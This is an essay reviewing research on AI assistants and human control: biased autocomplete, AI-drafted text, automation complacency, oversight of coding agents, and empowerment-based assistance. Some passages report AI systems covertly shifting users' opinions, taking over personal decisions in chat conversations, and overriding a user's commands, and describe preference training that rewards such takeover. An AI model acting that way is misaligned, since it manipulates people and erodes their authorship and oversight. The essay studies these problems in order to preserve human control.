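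*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The details here come from *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

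People who had the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so the shift did not come just from learning new arguments. However, people may have skimmed the list because they had no immediate use for it, while the suggestions kept appearing as they looked for something to say.

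About 30% of the people with suggestions never accepted one, and their attitudes shifted too. They were not a random group, since people who refuse every argument for testing probably like testing less than average to begin with. Without any influence from the suggestions, one would expect them to end up less favourable than the people who wrote alone, so the comparison probably understates how much the suggestions affected them. Because their attitudes shifted even though they accepted nothing, a record of accepted text, which most writing software could easily keep, would miss part of the influence.

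In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The attitudes of people who received suggestions again moved toward the AI's position, while those of people without suggestions did not. This is better evidence that opinions changed, because the researchers knew what each person had thought before.

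Most people who saw biased suggestions described the AI as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Some may have been right, since the average could shift this much even if many people didn't change at all. But the group as a whole was influenced, and people who had changed would have had the same impression as those who hadn't.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help, as they have against misinformation. They told some people about the bias before the writing task and others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Writers who get a general warning know that the suggestions are biased but not what they would have written without them, so they don't know how far to correct. The researchers wonder whether a warning would work better next to each biased suggestion. That might help, though it would be odd for software to show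 a suggestion while advising against it.

They did not set out to identify the cause, but Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities. People may have adjusted their stated attitude to fit what they had written, or inferred their attitude from it, as an observer would. Or the suggestions may have made arguments on one side come to mind more easily. This last explanation seems to fit best for people who accepted no suggestions, because they had written none of the AI's sentences, though the suggestions may still have influenced what they did write. If it is correct, the shift might shrink after people spend a few minutes thinking of arguments for the other side.

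The experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers deliberately biased the suggestions. An ordinary assistant may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different topics. But even a small bias could matter. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that widespread use of the same biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy. Friends' opinions also influence what people write, but different people have different friends, so much of that influence cancels out.

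### Reused words and similar texts

How much suggested text people keep depends a great deal on how they get it. PsyPost's *How college students actually use AI for their writing assignments* describes 50 papers by students who had used a chatbot during a pilot programme. More than half contained no text copied word for word from the chatbot, and copied text made up 8.2% of the writing overall. The students mostly began by asking for help with planning and sources, and usually asked for prose only late in the conversation. They may have been more restrained than usual because researchers could read their chats, but they used much less AI text than the roughly 30% in Zhang and colleagues' editor, where writers could add a sentence by pressing one key.

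People keep even more when they start from a finished draft. In Gero and colleagues' study, people who edited an AI draft changed it more than others changed their own prose, according to *Write the bad first draft yourself*. Even so, about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. If people had changed single words scattered evenly through the text, this would mean that they changed only about one word in 50, because

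$$(1 - 0.02)^5 \approx 0.90$$

If they replaced whole sentences and left the others alone, they could have changed up to about a tenth of the text. Either way, the AI had written most of the final text.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can restore their own voice by editing an AI draft. The 81 participants wrote texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote some of these alone, and for the rest they gave an AI the details and edited its draft until it sounded like them. A program that recognises authors by their style then compared the texts.

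Editing moved the AI drafts partway toward each person's own style, not just toward human writing in general. But the edited texts were still much closer to the AI's style than to the same person's unaided writing, and they resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled anything that person had written alone. The parts people left unchanged were largely the same for everyone. Texts by different people were 1.42 standard deviations more similar to one another if they had started as AI drafts.

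The writers did not experience this as a loss. They rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they wrote unaided. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose to edit AI drafts, 20 to write alone, and three to use the AI's text unchanged.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. People may have missed features that mark the text as an AI's, or the program may have counted features that people don't regard as part of their style. The study's design may also exaggerate the gap. The program learned each person's style from only two texts, written for different tasks, and an apology probably doesn't sound much like a wedding speech even when the same person writes both. This limitation affects the comparison with a person's own writing more than it affects the finding that different people's texts became more alike.

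Suggestions can make texts more alike even if each writer accepts only a few. Suppose 60% of people would describe a holiday as "amazing" and, for simplicity, the other 40% would all use the same alternative. Two people picked at random would choose the same word 52% of the time. If the software suggests "amazing" to everyone and a third of the other group accept it, 73% will write "amazing" and two people will match 61% of the time. Everyone could still have written something else, and those who accepted the suggestion may have thought the word good enough, so the loss of variety shows up only when someone compares the texts.

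Showing writers what the AI contributed might help. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes a system that recorded which parts of a text came from the AI. Writers who could see this record felt more agency and ownership, and it encouraged them to think about the AI's contribution. Such a record would be more useful to someone editing wedding vows than to the writers in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, because their record would be empty.

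### Advice, influence and lost authorship

A natural reply is that influence alone doesn't destroy authorship, because all writers are influenced by others. They have always read other people's arguments, borrowed phrases and shown drafts to friends. Baumler and colleagues mention online discussions in which some people call AI-assisted wedding vows "icky", while others see no difference between using AI and adapting examples found elsewhere.

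The reply is right about influence, but authorship also requires that the text depend on what the writer thinks. Suppose that, without help, supporters of standardised testing write in its favour 90% of the time and opponents 10% of the time. The difference, 0.80, is a rough measure of how far a writer's opinion determines the essay. If a friend then persuades a quarter of the opponents to support testing, they start writing in its favour because their opinion has changed, so opinion still determines the essay as much as before.

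An assistant might instead leave opponents' opinion unchanged but affect what they write. If they are tired or in a hurry, they might accept fluent sentences that support testing, and end up writing in favour of it 40% of the time. If supporters now do so 95% of the time, the difference between the two groups falls to 0.55. The opponents have lost some of their authorship, even though they could have rejected every sentence. The same is true of the slow typist who settles for a politer message than they meant.

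Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results present a harder case because the writers' opinions changed too. If someone now favours testing, their essay in favour of it passes the test of dependence. But this differs from persuasion in how the opinion changed. Someone persuaded by a friend can usually say which argument persuaded them, and can change their mind again if that argument turns out to be wrong. Most of the people who used biased autocomplete denied that it had influenced them, so they could hardly have examined the argument that changed their minds. In Anscombe's terms, they might answer the question "Why did you write that?" sincerely and fluently and still leave out part of the true explanation.

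People also absorb opinions from friends and newspapers without noticing, so autocomplete's influence differs from theirs in degree. The group that read a list of arguments shows roughly how much the same arguments persuade people who can see them as arguments. The additional shift among people who received them as suggestions for their own sentences is therefore a better estimate of what autocomplete adds to ordinary persuasion than the whole half-point shift.

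The defender could also point out that people kept their new opinions even when researchers told them about the bias right after they finished writing. They may have thought about those opinions and agreed with them, but they may equally have been unable to tell which ones to take back. Researchers could test this by repeating the second experiment, which collected everyone's earlier answers, then showing people both answers and the suggestions they had seen, and asking which answer they stand by. People who chose the new answer and could give a reason for it could reasonably call it their own, even though the reason first came from the assistant.

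## Over-reliance and the loss of actual control

The writers whose opinions shifted with their autocomplete could have rejected any suggestion, but most didn't notice its influence. Being able to overrule an assistant only helps people who notice when it goes wrong and know what to do instead. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem for decades in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where the automation is nearly always right but its rare mistakes can kill people.

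### Failing to check

Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system, so that its errors go unnoticed. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an omission behind the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit in 1987. The flaps and slats, which help the wings produce lift at low speed, were in the wrong position for take-off. The crew relied on a warning system that had failed and didn't check the settings, and all but one of the people on board died.

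*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to how people divide their attention.

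Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose an assistant makes one mistake in every 100 actions, checking an action takes five seconds and always reveals a mistake, and repairing an unnoticed mistake takes five minutes. Skipping the check then loses three seconds on average, while making it takes five. If a mistake takes an hour to repair, skipping loses 36 seconds on average, so the check is well worth making. But the user's early experience will probably be the same in both cases, because there is a 74% chance that the first 30 actions will contain no mistake. People can learn from ordinary use how often an assistant fails, but they may not learn how serious a failure is until one happens.

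### Taking over after watching

Someone who notices a failure may still be unable to deal with it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in which one engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, which hid the signs that would have prepared the pilot to take over. The pilot learned of the problem only when the autopilot failed too. The plane fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

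People who only watch a system are slower to detect its failures, know less about its current state and gradually lose the skills they need to control it by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares it with mind wandering, which makes people understand less of what they read. The comparison seems apt for anyone checking a long AI draft, since they supervise the AI entirely by reading.

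In a navigation experiment published in 1995, people worked with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, under arrangements that left them different amounts of control. After the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. How well they understood it depended heavily on how much control they had kept, probably because people who approve a machine's decisions process information more passively than people who make their own.

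Kaber and Endsley split the work more finely, into four functions of monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes that moved across a screen toward a deadline at its centre. The students couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Ten levels of automation assigned the four functions to the student, the computer or both. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer stopped helping three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen and asked what was happening and what would happen next.

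While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes if the computer helped only with implementation. They dealt with fewer when it also helped to generate strategies, perhaps because they had to consider its ideas as well as their own. A fuller account of this work, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that when the automation failed, students recovered less well if they had not been involved in implementation. Sharing implementation between person and computer therefore looks better than giving it entirely to either.

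### What more automation does

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a published exchange with Kaber, discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked these degrees from lowest to highest and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if an outcome rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
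|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better routine performance and worse performance after a failure, but the evidence for the first result is much stronger. The meta-analysis used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, neither the loss in performance after a failure (p of about 0.06) nor the loss of awareness (about 0.10) would be significant. Five experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect, and two, including the one with Kaber and Endsley's task, found more.

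Automating decisions seemed to matter most. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also selects an action. Among these, tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. People who choose the actions themselves have to keep working out what is going on, so they are better prepared when the automation fails. This explanation is convincing, but the −0.90 is less so because, judging from the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and some of the same researchers worked on both and on the meta-analysis.

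Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict what happens in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. The objection is serious for a nuclear plant but matters less for a robot arm or an email program, which ordinary people use for fairly simple tasks. Agents that work on large programs may be more like the plant.

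### When the mistake is about the user

Research on cockpits probably exaggerates the danger of over-reliance for assistance with a definite goal and a visible result. An operator in a control room has to judge whether a machine is right about something external, such as the pressure in a tank. An intent-inferring assistant instead guesses what the user wants, which the user ought to know better than any machine. If the pointer moves toward B, a user who wants A can detect the error without an instrument and easily take over by pushing the other way.

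Users lose this advantage when they can't see the whole result. An agent cleaning up a desktop may delete files and still leave the screen looking exactly as the user hoped. Users also lose it when they haven't fully decided what they want. Someone who asks for a letter turning down a job offer may not have settled how much to explain or whether to leave the door open. The AI decides both in its draft, and the user has to work out while reading whether they agree. Sharma, McCain and colleagues give a similar example in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot. A person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates their position and they submit it anyway, they have acted against their values despite knowing them and understanding the facts.

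The finding about decisions is therefore hard to apply to intent-inferring assistance. Such assistance is supposed to leave the decision to the person, which should keep them aware of what is happening. But a wrong guess replaces that decision, and a vague request leaves many smaller ones to the machine. In the autopilot study, Berberian and colleagues found that people felt less in control even when the machine chose only the heading and they did everything else. People who give an agent a vague request may not feel a similar drop to warn them, because they chose the request themselves.

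Complacency may also make users most likely to miss wrong guesses when they want something unusual. An assistant that relies on the user's habits is usually right, so the user learns to check it less, and most of its errors fall on unusual days. On those days the user at least knows that they want something different, whereas a pilot may not know that an engine is failing. But the user also needs to remember that the assistant tends to miss unusual wishes, which is hard when it has usually been right before.

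### Does the feeling of control help people catch errors?

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weak sense of agency may contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem. They cite evidence that people pay more attention to events they control, and remember things better if they felt agency over them. In several experiments, brain activity associated with monitoring the results of one's actions was weaker when people felt less agency. They also describe a driving experiment in which a supervision system got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the drivers still didn't engage in driving and couldn't prevent the car from hitting an object.

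The drivers may have crashed for reasons other than feeling less in control. The car had also given them less to do and a reason to trust it, and either could have slowed their reactions even if they had felt just as much in control. Other driving research is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often with partial automation, while others did not.

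A strong sense of control may cause its own problems. The experiments with the moving bar and the brain-controlled cursor showed that people can feel in control of a cursor that hardly responds to them, as long as it goes where they want. They then have no reason to test whether it would go somewhere else if they wanted it to.

One version of the dot task described earlier had people watch for late responses. Help from the computer made them less likely to notice a delay and also lowered their agency ratings. The help could have produced both results without either affecting the other, because the discarded key presses probably made the delay harder to see and the experimenters' instructions largely determined the ratings. The results therefore don't clearly support Pagliari and colleagues, though they are consistent with their view.

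Even an accurate sense of control would be an unreliable alarm. Suppose people feel a loss of control on 80% of an assistant's wrong guesses and on 10% of its right ones, perhaps because the motion is a little unexpected. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, only about 30% of these feelings will accompany a real error:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.30$$

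If the assistant improves to 99% accuracy, the figure falls to about 7%. People would then have good reason to start ignoring the feeling, because it would usually be a false alarm.

Testing whether felt control affects monitoring requires changing only the feeling. Nakashima and Kumada's white flash could do this, because it made people feel more in control of a moving circle without affecting when the circle stopped. Experimenters could add such a flash to an assisted pointer for half the participants, make the assistant occasionally choose the wrong target, and count how many of these errors each group corrects. More corrections with the flash would support Pagliari and colleagues, while fewer would suggest that the illusion of control makes people miss errors.

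### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Laboratory participants know that someone is watching them, and they rarely use a machine for long. Records from deployed products cover far more people and months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to carry out a user's task. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which is the period from when it starts working to when it stops.

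| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic uses the second row to argue that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent rather than given up on supervision, although the first row alone looks like complacency. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in later. On this view, the important thing is that users can intervene when necessary.

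That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections only 32% of the time. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns. Anthropic didn't measure how often the agent needed correcting, so we can't tell whether 3% is a lot. The two rows may also describe partly different people, since the published figures don't show whether the users who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt.

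The figures also don't show how much any one person changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged roughly five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most, from the beginning, to let an agent run.

Approving each action by hand isn't necessarily safer. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber article on AI security, gives an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's permission requests. That rate could come from careful users if 7% of the requests were bad, or from careless users who rejected a few at random. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that confirmation fatigue is real and that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. Willison prefers a mode in which software screens the agent's actions,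 though according to figures discussed in the post, it would still have let through 11% of the actions it was meant to stop. Frequent requests resemble the conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey associate with complacency, especially if the user is doing other work between prompts.

The agent can also stop on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. These questions return some of the decisions to the user, as OpenAI recommends for the agent that tidies a desktop. But they only help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so they don't help when it has confidently misunderstood a request.

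Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. People supervised less closely where a wrong assumption could affect more of the work, partly because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but a user has to notice a change to a file before reversing it, and someone returning to 45 minutes of an agent's work has a lot to check. Turns that long are very rare. The median lasted about 45 seconds, though the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

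All these figures concern an agent that starts work when someone asks it to. A coding assistant that acts unprompted also decides whether the programmer gets help at all, and it has to guess the goal from the code and recent edits. The programmer has no request to compare the result with. They may also have to stop mid-thought to judge an unexpected change, which takes attention away from the work that would tell them whether the change is right. An unprompted suggestion that waits for acceptance leaves the programmer more control than an unprompted edit, which stays in the code unless they notice and undo it. A low rate of undone edits could therefore mean that the edits were good or that nobody had looked at them.

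Usage records don't measure how much control people feel. A user might turn on automatic approval because they feel in charge and know they can stop the agent, because they are tired of prompts, or because they don't much care how a minor script works. A user who interrupts the agent might feel in control or might be trying to regain it. Anthropic could learn more by occasionally asking users, right after they turn on automatic approval or interrupt the agent, how much control they feel they have.

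### Messages sent as drafted

An agent's mistake in a program often shows up when the program fails, but a message that misrepresents its sender can still work, and the sender may realise only afterwards that it wasn't what they meant. Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They describe people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values.

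Authorship differs from both felt and actual control. Someone who can edit a draft but sends it unchanged still has actual control over what it says, but they have lost authorship if it expresses something they don't believe. People can also defer to a chatbot without losing authorship, for example when they ask for a tactful refusal and get exactly what they wanted.

Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what a user values or did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Even the most common severe form, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample). Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle.

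In one group of conversations, users had the chatbot write romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users appeared to send the texts with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. The recipients presumably believed they were getting to know the sender. These users were in a similar position to the slow typist choosing among drafted replies, except that they could easily have written their own.

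Some users later regretted sending messages exactly as the chatbot had drafted them, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The records can't show how common this is, because regret appears in them only if the person returns to tell the chatbot. Many cases are probably missing, but most people who sent a draft unchanged may have been happy with it.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. These ratings don't show that people who regretted their messages approved of the conversations that produced them, because many would have rated the response before sending anything, when all they knew was that the chatbot had given them a fluent answer to an awkward problem. A thumbs-up can also reflect satisfaction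 at being relieved of a decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer.

Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New models came out around then, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal matters.

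The ratings matter beyond these conversations because developers train chatbots on human preferences. A common method is to train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then reward the chatbot for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes scored the response with greater potential for disempowerment higher. If people rate a chatbot highly for taking over a decision and only later wish they had made it themselves, training on their immediate ratings will teach it to take over more.

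## Measuring actual control, and building assistants that preserve it

Developers who don't want to train assistants to take over decisions need a measure of control that doesn't depend on user satisfaction. The obvious way to test actual control is to change what users want and see whether the outcome changes accordingly.

### Changing what the user wants

This counterfactual test holds the situation fixed, changes the user's goal, and checks whether the outcome changes with it. Experimenters can't observe the same person at the same moment with two different goals, so they would run many trials from the same starting point and pick the goal at random each time. The assistant must not know which goal they picked. It should also keep any expectations it has formed from the user's habits, because those may lead it to override an unusual goal.

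With writing, experimenters also need to record what people want before the assistant starts, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment. Otherwise an autocomplete that changes a writer's opinion would pass the test, because the finished essay would match the writer's new opinion.

The simplest practical measure is the success rate on goals to which the assistant assigns a low probability, because the overall success rate can be high even if users never reach those goals.

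Another measure is how much time and effort a user needs to overrule a wrong guess. In the earlier pointer example, where the system initially gave A a probability of 0.05, four full-speed pushes toward A moved the pointer only as far as 1.8 unassisted pushes would have, so the wrong guess wasted about 2.2 pushes. The disagreement angle used with robot arms measures how far the machine departs from a command at one moment, but not how much work the user must do to get the right result anyway.

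Experimenters can also measure what share of the assistant's wrong guesses users detect. They have to plant the errors themselves, because records of ordinary use mostly show the errors that somebody noticed. They should count false alarms too, since a user who rejects every suggestion catches every mistake. Complacency takes time to develop, so a test in the first hour may overestimate how many errors users catch.

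These measures combine into the chance that a user gets an unusual goal:

$$P(\text{success}) = r + (1 - r)\,d\,k$$

Here r is the chance that the assistant guesses the unusual goal correctly, d is the chance that the user notices a wrong guess, and k is the chance that they then correct it. With r = 0.2, d = 0.5 and k = 0.9, the user succeeds 56% of the time. Improving the assistant's guesses isn't always the best way to give people more control. Doubling r to 0.4 raises the success rate to 67%, but leaving r at 0.2 and making mistakes easier to see, so that d rises to 0.9, raises it to 85%.

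### Control in bits

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, puts control on a single scale. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as the largest possible mutual information between a person's choices and the states that result:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\big]$$

Here s is the current situation, A is the person's choice of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the choice is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that depends on the choice. The maximum is over all the probabilities a person could assign to their possible choices.

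If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors around a person. Opening doors B and C lets the person reach two places, so their empowerment is one bit if staying put doesn't count. Opening A and D as well adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

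Now suppose a user has two goals, A and B, and wants A 90% of the time. If a system misreads or misses both goals at the same rate e, its empowerment is

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

| | Success when the user wants A | Success when the user wants B | Overall success | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User alone, with 30% error | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Assistant that always goes to A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 bits |
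| Assistant that reads the user's choice with 10% error | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

Both assistants raise overall success from 70% to 90%. One of them more than quadruples the user's control, and the other removes it.

A sensible designer could easily build the bad assistant. Suppose the assistant is given only the user's signal, which is wrong 30% of the time, and the fact that the user wants A 90% of the time. When the signal indicates B, the probabilities of A and B are in the ratio 0.9 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.7, so A is still almost four times as likely. An assistant that picks the most likely goal will always go to A after one signal, and would need three B signals in a row to choose B. To do better without lowering overall success, it needs more information, which it could get by waiting for more signals or by asking the user.

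The empowerment figures assume that the user chooses each goal equally often, which maximises the mutual information here. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the mutual information calculated from how the person actually behaves. For someone who wants B only one time in ten, effective empowerment is 0.21 bits with the better assistant and 0.04 bits without an assistant. It is easier to estimate from data but gives little weight to rare goals, so the maximum seems better for judging whether someone could still get something unusual.

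Neither version measures whether users reach the target they intended. A pointer that always went to the wrong one of two targets would still score a full bit, because the user could learn to aim at the other one. Researchers should therefore also report the success rate for each goal.

### Staying close to the user's own action

One way to preserve control is to change the user's action only when it is clearly bad. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. At each step, the copilot does the following:

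1. A neural network estimates the value Q of every available action, given the state of the game and the key the player is pressing.
2. The copilot discards actions whose value is too far below the best one.
3. It carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the player's.

An action survives the second step if

$$Q(a) - Q_{\text{worst}} \geq (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

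In this formula, alpha is the copilot's tolerance of the player's mistakes, so a higher alpha means less help. The main study set alpha to 0.6, which means the copilot accepts a player's action if its value is at least 40% of the way from that of the worst action to that of the best.

The flags moved at random between games and the copilot couldn't see them, so the set-up comes close to the counterfactual test. In simulations without a pilot, the copilot landed successfully only 2.6% of the time. Twelve people played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, and all of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with its help. They also succeeded more often than the copilot did alone, and the extra success had to come from what they knew about the flags. But they crashed more often than the copilot did alone, because the tolerance that let them steer also let them make mistakes.

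Players had mixed feelings about sharing control. Eleven of the 12 surveyed in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) preferred playing with the copilot, but seven agreed at least somewhat that it was too aggressive and didn't give them enough control. With the copilot, they had less control over the thrusters but more over where the spacecraft ended up.

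The 2018 study also had four people fly a real drone to a landing pad and point its camera at an object that only they knew about. They had full control while pressing keys, and the copilot took over completely when they weren't. People tended to turn the camera toward the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad. All four strongly agreed that they understood what the copilot was trying to do. With so few people, this is mostly an anecdote, but taking turns may make the copilot's contribution easier to understand than blending its commands with the user's.

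In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) similarly trained assistants to adjust the user's actions as little as possible while meeting constraints that don't depend on the user's goal. Such constraints can still rule out something a user wants. The Lunar Lander copilot was trained with penalties for speed and tilt, so it would probably resist a player who wanted to show off with a fast, tilted descent.

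How much control these assistants leave users depends on when one measures it. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) scored interfaces by the mutual information between a user's command and the change of state that followed, using over 540,000 time steps from earlier user studies. In most of the tasks, higher scores went with better performance. But in the 2018 Lunar Lander data, the correlation was strongly negative. The copilot had prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, so a command had little immediate effect. Because a crashed spacecraft can't respond to commands, the same interventions gave players more influence later in the game. When the researchers instead measured influence on the end of the game, the correlation became positive.

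They made this change after seeing the negative result, so it doesn't independently confirm the measure. Their explanation is still convincing, and it means a designer has to decide which moments matter. Someone landing a spacecraft cares mainly about the landing, while someone steering a wheelchair through a crowd may care about every second.

The same researchers then used the score to train an interface from scratch. Twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose directions the software had rotated by a random angle, and the software adjusted the angle to raise the score. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or an exactly reversed one in under 30 minutes. Both convey the user's commands equally well, and people can learn to use either, but they probably don't feel the same. Evans and colleagues' participants seldom felt in control when the experimenters reversed their brain-controlled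 cursor. A high score is therefore not a reliable measure of how control feels, and researchers still need the rating scales.

### Assistants that try to increase empowerment

Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase the user's empowerment directly, without guessing a goal. Their first test used a simulated person on a grid, boxed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. These are the results when the person started at the centre:

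| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, without the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it worked. When it failed, the assistant put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so neither ever changed what they were doing. The assistant that increased empowerment did not use a list of goals, so it could not infer the wrong one.

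Empowerment in Lunar Lander takes too long to calculate during play, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. From each state, they simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied. They gave a copilot a small reward for states with more variation. The substitute assumes that random disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere. In gusty wind, the positions could vary widely without the player having any more influence over them.

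Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the extra reward. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the first and 17% with the second. They also agreed more strongly that they had sufficient control over the spacecraft with the first (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Even with the first copilot, players on average leaned toward agreeing that it often overrode useful commands (4.5). The study didn't compare either copilot with playing alone, so it can't show whether the copilots increased players' control or the first just reduced it less than the second.

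When Du and colleagues made the extra reward too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land. It hovered instead, because a spacecraft in the air can still reach many places that it can't reach once it has landed.

Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate effective empowerment in more complicated settings. Their software learns to predict the future with and without the person's latest action as an input. If including the action improves the prediction, the action had some influence, and the assistant receives a reward for it. They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points on average, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then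 add one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

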